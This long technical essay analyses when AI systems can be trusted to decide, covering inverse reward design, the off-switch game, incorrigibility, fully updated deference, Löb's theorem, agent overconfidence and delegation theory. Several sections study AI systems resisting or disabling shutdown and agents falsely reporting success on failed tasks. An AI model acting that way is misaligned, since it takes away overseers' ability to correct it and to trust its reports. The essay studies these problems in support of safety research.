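Agreement among reward models is much stronger evidence when their errors are independent. If five models each have an independent 10% chance of overrating a bad answer, all five will overrate it about once in 100,000 cases. If they share a flaw because they learned from the same data, all five will overrate it 10% of the time, and their agreement will make the answer look safe. The best-known experiments on ensembles are now about three years old, and Aouad and colleagues still say only that such methods can mitigate the problem. The evidence supports using an ensemble as a precaution, but not treating agreement as proof.

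### Reading the stated reward as evidence

All these rules take the value model's score as given and limit its influence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the designer's choice of score, or reward, as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour in them. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but weak evidence of what the designer wants in others.

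In the paper's main example, a robot crosses a map to reach a target. The designer expects dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that favours the paths. The real map also contains lava, which the designer never considered and the reward doesn't cover. A robot that takes the reward literally treats lava as harmless and walks across it whenever that shortens the route.

Let w be a possible true reward, w′ the one the designer wrote, and M the situations the designer had in mind. The robot applies Bayes' rule:

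P(w | w′, M) is proportional to P(w′ | w, M) × P(w)

The designer is more likely to write w′ if the behaviour it produces in M is good according to w:

P(w′ | w, M) is proportional to e^(k × value under w of the behaviour that w′ produces in M)

where k measures how carefully the designer chooses. No map in M contains lava, so changing the value of lava in w has no effect on this probability. The robot learns that the designer prefers paths to grass, but its belief about lava stays exactly where the prior put it.

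Uncertainty about the reward for crossing lava isn't enough to make the robot avoid it. Suppose the robot's prior treats every reward from −100 to 100 as equally likely. The average is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward still takes the short cut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined reward inference with cautious planning, which compares routes by how well they do under unfavourable rewards drawn from the robot's beliefs. Their robot usually went around the lava.

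In the website example, the designer may have written the value model for ordinary repairs, none of which destroys records. A system using inverse reward design would treat the score for the deletion as uncertain, but not the other scores. It would move to the new database, giving up 10 points if every estimate is right. A pessimistic system would give up 20, because it also penalizes uncertainty about whether the move will work.

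The method depends on the system detecting that something is new. A robot that recorded only "passable" and "impassable" ground could not distinguish lava from dirt. A robot that could detect novelty would avoid lava, but it would also avoid harmless new things, such as a bridge. And if the stated reward already produced bad behaviour in the situations the designer considered, the system would draw the wrong conclusions about what the designer wanted. The 2017 experiments used small grid maps, so they show that the idea can work but provide little evidence about complex tasks.

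### What each rule assumes is known

Small changes to the website example show how much each rule relies on its inputs. If the engineers deleted records 20% of the time, the quantilizer with q = 0.2 would delete them every time. If the deletion's error range were 85 to 95, the pessimistic rule would choose it. A worst-case planner would also choose deletion if nobody needed the records in every model in its set.

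| Rule | What someone must know | How far anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | That every action above the threshold is acceptable | Only by examining the actions |
| Quantilization | That the base distribution rarely does serious harm | Past records, if the situation is similar and rare disasters would show up in them |
| Lower limits | That the error ranges are valid for the actions the system may pick | How often past ranges contained the truth |
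| Worst case over models | That the set contains the truth, or a partial description of it | Evidence can rule models out but can't show that none is missing |
| KL penalty | That the base is safe and a small divergence keeps it safe | Tests at the same level of optimization |
| Inverse reward design | Which situations the designer had in mind | Asking the designer |

Past records are most useful for common errors. If a base distribution causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, a record of 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of containing no example. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause that disaster as often as once in 100 decisions.

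## Whether a system can tell when its own judgment is unreliable

Most of these choice rules work only if someone can say where the estimates are likely to be wrong. A system could supply that information itself and hand doubtful decisions back to a person, but it would need a reason to do so and the ability to tell which decisions are doubtful.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a simple case in which a robot has three options. It can take an action whose value to a person is U, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims only to maximize value for the person, but it is unsure what U is.

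If the person judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative. Asking her is then never worse than deciding alone:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never below U and never below zero.

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Acting without asking is worth 0.50 on average. The action has a 31% chance of being harmful, and if the person vetoes it in those cases, the average rises to 0.70. The table shows how the benefit of asking depends on the robot's uncertainty. The last column gives the error rate at which asking stops being worthwhile, assuming the person errs equally often whatever the stakes.

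| Standard deviation of belief | Value of acting alone | Value of asking | Error rate at which the benefit vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.502 | 0.4% |

A robot that is nearly sure gains only 0.002 by asking a person, so it would act alone if that person made one mistake in 200 decisions.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this by letting the person allow the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgment. With β = 1, she is wrong about 48% of the time when U is 0.1 but only 5% when U is 3. For the robot with a standard deviation of 1, asking at this value of β does as well on average as not asking, even though the person is wrong in 31% of cases. The robot can therefore benefit from asking a person who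 makes many mistakes, if most of them are small.

If the person's decision is unrelated to U, the action's value to them, asking is no better than exposing the robot to random power cuts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer a toddler an off switch on the way to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

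Designers can't make a system safe just by making it doubt everything. In a version of the game where the robot received a noisy signal of the person's preferences, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More doubt than that strengthened its incentive to ask but reduced the value it produced, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

### A system that is confident and wrong

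The robot calculates the benefit of asking from its own beliefs. If it is certain that U lies between 1 and 3 when U is really −10, it will calculate that a veto could only block a good action. It will then act without asking if asking has any downside.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can outweigh all the benefits of a system that usually works. In its example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ points. Only the person giving the system information knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programming error reverses a sign, so that the system scores the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty system then chooses the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ.

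The error and the harmful value of θ coincide in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is −1.05. An off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty system still predicts a gain from continuing. Carey examined several remedies.

| Arrangement | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|
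| The system decides whether to obey the switch | Negative |
| The program forces it to obey | Positive (one simple strategy earns 0.9) |
| The program forces it to obey, but it can avoid situations where the switch works | Negative |
| It also receives a large reward for shutting down | Zero, because a sound system shuts down too |
| It receives the reward it would have expected from continuing | Positive if avoiding the switch costs it a little, negative if avoiding it brings a small gain |

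One reply is that the system should allow for such errors. Suppose it correctly assigns a 10% probability to a sign error, and people press the switch by mistake 0.5% of the time. A press raises its probability that the risky action is harmful from 5% to about 91%, so it obeys. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that an overconfident system would be hard to correct, and left the problem of wrong models for future work. But the reply covers only errors that someone included in the system's beliefs. Carey argues that reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable, so practical systems will use approximations that may contain their own mistakes.

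Another proposal is to test the system's model before trusting it. A person makes the decisions at first, and the system takes over only if it has predicted them accurately. Carey describes a system that treats two actions as one. It predicts perfectly that the person will take "the action", passes the test, and then always carries out the worse of the two. If the better one was shutting down, the system would ignore every later instruction to shut down. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. Shutdown would then depend on much less code, but this leaves open how to design the incentives.

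### A system with nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that a system has a reason to defer to people only while it expects them to know something it doesn't. The LessWrong article *updated deference* explains this problem, called "fully updated deference". As a system learns from people's behaviour, it becomes less uncertain and gains less from asking them, as in the table for the off-switch game.

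The system may resist being switched off even before it has learned much. Suppose it could disable the switch, learn U by watching people, and then decide. If watching lowers the payoff by c points, this plan is worth 0.70 − c, while asking a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 0.61. The system therefore prefers to disable the switch if c is less than about 0.09. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that the robot in their game learns about U only from the person's decision about the switch.

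The disagreement is partly about what the system is uncertain of. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI system that is supposed to serve human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it would accept advice on that, but no such advice could lead it to abandon paperclips.

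If the system's beliefs would eventually lead it to the correct values, it does little harm when it stops deferring. *Updated deference* accepts this but adds that nobody yet knows how to specify such beliefs. The objection therefore matters most when the system will end up with wrong values. This makes it a version of Carey's objection in which the system becomes falsely confident through learning.

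The article argues that designers can't preserve deference by making some of the uncertainty impossible to resolve, because the system has no reason to let humans decide if their behaviour reveals nothing about the true values. It will instead maximize the average over the possibilities that remain. If it can't tell whether paperclips or staples are valuable, it might fill half the universe with each.

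Watching what a person does may leave a system with doubts that a veto could settle. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a system inferring a person's goal from an action can remain uncertain even if the person acts perfectly. Suppose the system starts with 50% confidence in the true goal. If the action is the only best one for that goal and one of two equally good ones for another goal, the system's confidence rises only to 67%. If the action is the only best one for both goals, its confidence stays at 50%. The person could then add information by objecting to a specific plan. But the system could listen to the objection and still keep the final decision for itself, so its need for information doesn't guarantee that it will leave the person in control.

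### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

A system might also report that an action is so safe that nobody needs to check it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why very small risk estimates deserve suspicion. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. An expert's calculation gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

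P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than reported. If an action would gain 1 point and the catastrophe would lose 10 million, the expected loss rises from 0.01 points at the reported risk to 10 points at the corrected risk, so the action is no longer worthwhile.

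One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals examined papers as closely as the leading ones do, they would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where errors can kill, about 1–2% of drug doses were wrong. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. If the probabilities that these are adequate are 99.9%, 99% and 99% respectively, the argument has a 2.1% chance of a flaw.

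The conclusion depends heavily on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. A flawed argument doesn't by itself make a disaster likely. If the chance of catastrophe were only one in a million even when the argument was flawed, the total risk would be about two in a billion, only twice the reported figure. Some reported risks, though, are far smaller than even this added risk from a flawed argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, below 10⁻⁴⁰.

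A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed only once in a million cases, and the total probability in the original example falls to about two in a billion. An AI system that reviews its own argument doesn't provide this independence.

### Why a reasoner cannot prove that its proofs are sound

Mathematical proof might seem to remove such doubts, but a reasoner can't use its own proofs to show that everything it proves is true. The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With □P meaning "P is provable", the theorem is

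□(□P → P) → □P

If a reasoner can prove the statement "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can also prove P. So a reasoner that could prove "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent reasoner therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, even if it never makes a mistake.

Löb's theorem creates a difficulty for a system building a successor. Suppose the system takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, and the successor must follow the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor without checking every future decision, the system would have to prove, for each action, "if the successor proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". The theorem implies that the system could then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. It could instead approve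 a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one.

Löb's theorem can also distort a system's reasoning about its own choices. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, a program can take $5 or $10. It knows its own code and searches for proofs about how much each choice would get it. Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

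1. If the program found a proof of P, it would take the $5.
2. P would then be true, because the program wouldn't take the $10, and in logic a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
3. The program can therefore prove that a proof of P would make P true.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. A program that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

A program that searched for less time would have found no proof and taken the $10 by default. More reasoning leads to a worse choice here, and the program can't detect its mistake by reasoning longer.

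### What weaker forms of trust recover

A reasoner can also trust its future self without proof, but then it may put off a task forever because it can always do it later. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. In a middle course they call Vingean reflection, an agent doesn't predict what its future self will do but has grounds to trust that it will pursue the agent's goals well. For example, a driver can plan a route through an unfamiliar city without deciding in advance how she will steer at each moment.

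Standard Bayesian theory can't describe well how a system assesses its own judgment, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including its own future decisions. According to Demski and Garrabrant, formal results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as satisficers. They also note that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize, so a system's successors might not keep its cautious choice rule.

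In logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring proof, and revises them as it computes more. If these probabilities are treated as market prices, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

In the long run, such a reasoner trusts its own later judgment. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 90% now. It also becomes nearly certain that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the reasoner is confident of these things without having proved them in general. However, the guarantees set no time by which the reasoner must meet them,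 and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. They also concern beliefs about logic and don't show that a system's goals are right.

### How well AI agents predict their own success

Current AI systems don't choose by proof, so the practical question is whether their stated confidence matches their results. This match, called calibration, isn't enough to decide which tasks to give a system. An agent that succeeds on 27% of tasks and always reports a 27% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Researchers measure the ability to make this distinction, called discrimination, with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

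*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task, and a second copy estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after inspecting the finished code. In a third version, the second copy had to look for bugs in the code before giving its estimate.

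| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Seeing the finished code seemed to make them slightly worse at telling successes from failures, perhaps because plausible code made the reviewer more confident. With 100 tasks, the differences weren't statistically significant.

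The size of the error in an agent's confidence matters if the agent hands back tasks it doubts it can do. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each success, loses 1 point for each failure, and attempts a task only if it puts its chance of success above 50%. If it succeeds 22% of the time but always reports 77%, it attempts everything and loses an average of 0.56 points per task. Correcting its reports to 22% would stop the losses, but the agent would hand back every task, including the ones it could have done.

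Searching for bugs made the estimates less inflated. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to 0.30. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates reduced it to 0.01, so a record of past results could provide everything the bug search added for this model. For the other two models, the bug search lowered confidence more on failures than on successes, which suggests that it also uncovered real problems.

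Agreement between models was a poor guide to whether they were right. Before the work began, all three made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When the reviewers searched for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Confidence during long tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that models did not reliably get better at judging their chances of success as they worked. They asked ten models for an estimate after every step of 499 programming tasks, and all ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models with extra training in reasoning did no better than the others.

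In other studies, confidence fell during the work, but the drop gave observers little information about whether an attempt would succeed. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, average confidence for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell somewhat more on successful attempts than on failed ones. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that mean confidence on long tasks fell from 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the end, though only 31% of attempts succeeded. The studies disagree about whether confidence rises or falls, possibly because they used different models, tasks and prompts, but all of them found substantial overconfidence.

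Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model had an even chance of being able to complete each contract, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about zero.

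The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so most of the losses came from the estimates being too high. In this experiment, Barkan and colleagues didn't let the models reason at length before deciding, and later models may do better. The result still suggests that correcting a model's confidence could improve its decisions without changing how it chooses based on that confidence.

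### Claims of success after failure

A principal often sees only an agent's final report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared such reports with the actual state of the software on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps. Agents that explicitly declared when they had finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. AI judges often accepted these claims because the closing messages sounded confident.

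An agent's claim that it has finished may rest on real but incomplete work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. The user never received the changes because the agent had uploaded them to a different place from the one the user's request was tracking. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 noticed a wrong date at step 124 of 210 while processing an expense claim and planned to correct it. It later reported success, but the task failed verification.

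Newer systems differ widely in how well they can tell when their own judgment is unreliable. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gave three AI systems 75 attempts each at controlling a robot and compared their final claims with an independent check.

| System | Successful attempts | Failures it reported as failures | Failures it reported as successes | Share of success claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
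| Astra | 55 | 70.0% | 15.0% | 95% |
| First Opus system | 37 | 36.8% | 34.2% | 73% |
| Second Opus system | 34 | 29.3% | 26.8% | 73% |

The remaining failures ended without a report, for example because the system ran out of its allowance. Astra's claims were more reliable partly because it failed less often and partly because it recognized a larger share of its failures. These results come from one set of robot tasks, so the ranking may not carry over to other work.

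### Training an agent to predict failure

Developers can train agents to report better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a model with 7 billion parameters for the accuracy of its confidence at every step:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, an agent earns 0.79 on average by reporting 30% and 0.54 by reporting 80%.

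After the agent was trained on recorded attempts, its AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 across three simulated environments (household tasks, text games and online shopping). Part of this gain may reflect the number of steps so far and the length of the output rather than self-knowledge, since a formula using only those two factors scored higher than the trained agent in two of the three environments. When Hathidara removed their influence, the trained agent still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained agent scored close to chance.

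Training the agent on its own attempts in the household environment cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. It learned to predict from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Such an agent could help a principal decide which tasks to keep, but it would give little warning when a task it usually completes was going wrong.

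## When it is rational to hand a decision to a system that may be wrong

A system that can detect its limits can hand back some of the decisions it would get wrong, but the principal still has to decide whether to give it the rest. Doing so is rational if the system's choices would turn out better than the ones the principal would make without it, so the system doesn't have to be perfect. People let doctors choose treatments and advisers choose investments, even though a doctor may spend less time on a case than the patient would like and an adviser charges fees the client would rather not pay.

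### Total trust

In the simplest case, the system shares the principal's values and has the same options, but holds different beliefs. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out when someone should prefer an expert's choice to her own in every possible decision. Their condition is total trust. On learning that the expert expects a quantity to be at least t, the principal must expect it to be at least t too:

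E_p[X | E_s(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Here X is any quantity that depends on the state of the world, E_s(X) is the expert's estimate of X, and E_p is the principal's estimate given the information after the bar. The condition must hold for every X and every t.

The theorem states that a principal totally trusts an expert exactly when, in every decision problem, she expects the expert's choice to be worth at least as much as any option she could pick herself. It assumes finitely many possible states of the world.

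If a principal lacks total trust in a system, there is always some decision she should keep for herself. Suppose the system is equally likely to rate an investment at 10 points or 2, but the principal would expect only 6 points if she learned that the rating was 10. The alternative is a sure 8 points. If she delegates, the system invests when its rating is 10, which gives her an average of 6 points, and takes the sure 8 otherwise. Her overall average is then 7 points, less than the 8 she would get by choosing the alternative herself.

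Conversely, a principal who totally trusts the system will be willing to let it choose. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and let X be the value of A minus the value of B. The system picks A when it expects X to be positive. Under total trust, the principal then expects X to be positive too, so she also prefers A. The same argument applies to B with the options swapped. Dorst and colleagues give a longer proof for any finite number of options.

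*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with two states, a and b, which the principal considers equally likely. In state a, the expert is 80% confident of a. In state b, it is 90% confident of b. One bet wins a point in state a and loses a point in state b, and another does the reverse. The principal expects zero from either bet. The expert takes the winning bet in both states, so the principal expects to gain a point by delegating. An expert that gave the true state only 20% would always take the losing bet, and the principal would lose a point by delegating to it.

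Unlike an older principle called Reflection, total trust doesn't require the principal to adopt the expert's probabilities when she learns them. In this example, when she learns that the expert is 80% confident of a, she can be certain that the state is a. Reflection rules out deferring to any expert who may be unsure that its own opinions are the right ones to follow, but total trust allows it. A system's doubts about its own judgment are therefore not in themselves a reason to reject its choices.

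### Why a good accuracy score is not enough

Dorst and colleagues also proved that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if people get their best expected score by reporting their honest estimates. Squared error is one such measure, but a good score on it alone doesn't justify delegation.

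A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows why. A machine has a 20% chance of being faulty. If it is faulty, the system is certain of the fault, and if it is sound, the system puts the chance of a fault at 40%. The principal always says 20%. The average squared errors are

system: 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.128

principal: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160

The system is more accurate. But suppose a repair gains 7 points if the machine is faulty and loses 3 if it is sound. Even at an estimated 40% chance of a fault, the expected gain is 1 point, so the system orders the repair every time. The principal loses 1 point on average. Without the system, she would have left the machine alone and lost nothing.

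Trustworthy probabilities for single events don't guarantee good choices. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which the principal trusts the expert's probability for every event, even conditional on any other event, but should not let the expert decide whether to take one particular gamble.

| True state | Principal's probability | Expert's probabilities for states 1, 2 and 3 | Gamble pays | Expert's estimate of the gamble |
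|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 45%, 10%, 45% | 29 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 56% | 15%, 70%, 15% | −3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 27% | 30%, 10%, 60% | −13 | 0.6 |

The expert expects a gain in every state, so it always accepts the gamble, but the principal expects to lose 0.26 points. To rely on a system's choices, she has to trust its estimates of the amounts at stake, such as money or time, as well as its yes-or-no forecasts.

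### Why delegating every decision requires near agreement

Total trust assumes that the system shares the principal's values. Herrmann and colleagues extended the analysis to systems whose values differ from hers, when she is uncertain about both their values and their beliefs. They proved that she can prefer to delegate every decision only if a strong condition holds: whenever she would strictly prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the system believes and values, the system must strictly prefer it too.

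For example, suppose a traveller values an hour of her time at $20, but her travel system acts as if she valued it at $30. Both would take a taxi that saves an hour for $15, and both would refuse one that costs $35. If the taxi costs $25, the system would take it and she would refuse. A system that may face any decision may face this one, which the traveller would rather make herself.

The proof shows that for any such disagreement, there is a decision the principal is better off making themselves. It uses two actions that have the same result unless the system holds those beliefs and values. If it does, one action does what the principal would want and the other does what the system prefers. The system picks the second, so the principal expects to lose by letting it choose.

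The theorem assumes that the possible actions include these combinations and that the system is certain of its own beliefs and values, so it doesn't cover the self-doubting expert in the two-state example. It also doesn't measure how much the principal would lose. The travel system fails the test because of a $5 mistake about a taxi, even if it saves her hundreds of dollars on flights. The result is a good reason not to hand over every decision without limits, but a principal who can accept small losses in some decisions for larger gains in others needs a different test.

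### Delegating one kind of decision

A principal who hands over only one kind of decision can tolerate much more disagreement. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know in advance. She puts the chance of rain at 50%. The system's forecast will be either 60% or 40%, and she thinks it is far too cautious because she is certain that it will rain if the forecast is 60% and stay dry if it is 40%. The table gives her average profit at three prices.

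| Price | Decide alone | Let the system decide | Hear the forecast, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.35 |
| $0.50 | $0 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| $0.90 | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

Whatever the ticket's price, she doesn't expect to lose by delegating, although she disagrees with the system about some purchases. At $0.90, for example, the system refuses a ticket that she would buy after hearing a forecast of 60%. She would do even better to hear the forecast and choose for herself, if she has the time and can understand it. Delegation is most useful when she can't, because there are too many decisions or they must be made too quickly.

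People normally trust experts only on certain topics. They rely on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Dorst and colleagues suspect that their theorem also holds for a single topic, so that trusting an expert's estimates on that topic would be equivalent to preferring the expert's choices there. They have proved only that preferring the choices implies trusting the estimates. For now, a principal with good reason to trust a system's estimates on one topic can't use the general theorem to justify delegating every decision on that topic.

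If she knows roughly which decisions will arise and how often, she can still work out the average payoff of the system's choices and of her own, and delegate if the system's average is higher.

### Two boxes

Herrmann and colleagues apply this idea to a principal who can open a box or leave it shut. They score each decision rule by its losses minus its gains, but their printed scores don't match the table in their appendix. Average payoffs are simpler and easier to check.

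The first box contains −5, 3 or 8 points, each equally likely, and leaving it shut earns zero. Opening it earns 2.00 points on average, so the principal opens it. An expert first learns one value that is not in the box. He values opening the box at either 4 points more than she does or 3 points less, with equal probability. The table shows what happens after he learns which value he can rule out.

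| Values still possible | Average if opened | Expert who adds 4 | Expert who subtracts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 or 3 | −1.0 | Opens | Leaves shut |
| −5 or 8 | 1.5 | Opens | Leaves shut |
| 3 or 8 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens |

The expert who adds 4 always opens the box, so the principal gets the same 2.00 she would get without him. The expert who subtracts 3 misses a good opportunity and earns her only 1.83. Since she doesn't know which expert she has, delegating is worth 23/12, or about 1.92, and she should keep the decision. An expert who shared her values would earn her 2.33. So would an expert whose bias was less than 1 point in either direction, because it would change none of his choices.

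The second box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so the principal leaves it shut and gets nothing. The expert again learns one value that is not in the box. He cares about the square root of a gain or loss, so he values the four outcomes at −20, 5, 10 and 15.

| Value ruled out | Expert's average score for opening | Expert's choice | Principal's average if opened |
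|---|---|---|---|
| −$400 | 10 | Opens | $116.67 |
| $25 | 1.67 | Opens | −$25.00 |
| $100 | 0 | Leaves shut | −$50.00 |
| $225 | −1.67 | Leaves shut | −$91.67 |

Delegating is worth (116.67 − 25)/4, or about $22.90, so the principal should hire the expert for any fee below that. This assumes that the expert leaves the box shut when he is indifferent, which he is once he has ruled out $100. If he opened it then, delegating would be worth only about $10.40.

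Herrmann and colleagues set the fee at $50 and conclude that she should delegate. Doing so would lose her about $27 on average. Even if she paid only when the expert opened the box, which he does half the time, she would lose about $2 on average. They also describe the expert as averse to risk and say this protects her from the large loss. But taking square roots shrinks large losses as well as large gains. After ruling out $25, he opens a box that someone maximizing their average payoff would leave shut.

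We can compare each expert with one who has the same information but shares the principal's values. This separates the benefit of the expert's information from the loss caused by the expert's different values.

| | First box (points) | Second box (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal decides alone | 2.00 | 0 |
| Gain from better information | 0.33 | 29.17 |
| Loss from different values | 0.42 | 6.25 |
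| Expert decides, before any fee | 1.92 | 22.92 |

In the first box, the principal already has a good choice, so information adds little and a moderate bias is enough to cancel that benefit. In the second, she can't safely act without information, so she gains from delegating even though the expert sometimes opens a box that she would leave shut. She therefore can't decide whether to use a system only by measuring how far its values are from hers.

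### Reach

A system may also have options that the principal lacks, or face decisions she would never face. Herrmann and colleagues call this the system's reach. Their examples are sophisticated manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiation. In their illustration, the principal and the system have the same values and beliefs, but the system has access to two more boxes.

| Box | Possible values | Average if opened | Who has access |
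|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | System only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | System only |

If the box is chosen at random from those available, the principal earns an average of 0.67 points alone and 1.90 through the system. She could give up as many as 1.23 points for the system's reach without doing worse than she would alone, even though the system has no more information than she does.

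Giving a system access to more options does harm when it misjudges the added ones. Suppose the system also has access to a sixth box, which is worth −60 points because it causes damage that the system's value model ignores. The system scores this box at 6 and opens it whenever it comes up, so the average payoff falls from 1.90 to −8.42. If the system could pick any box, it would choose the sixth every time. Without access to that box, it would choose the fifth and earn 5 points. The principal can therefore prevent the loss by withholding access to the sixth box, without correcting the value model.

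Herrmann and colleagues note that delegation could benefit the principal even if the system tried to minimize her payoff, provided that its worst option was better than her best. More often, how much doubt about a system's values she can accept depends on what the system can affect. In the second box example, an expert who wanted her to lose would open the box whenever he expected a loss, which would cost her about $42 on average. Before any fee, she could accept up to a 35% chance that he was such an expert. If a hostile expert could also access her savings and lose her $100,000, she could accept a chance of only about 1 in 4,400.

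### Delegation when the bias is known

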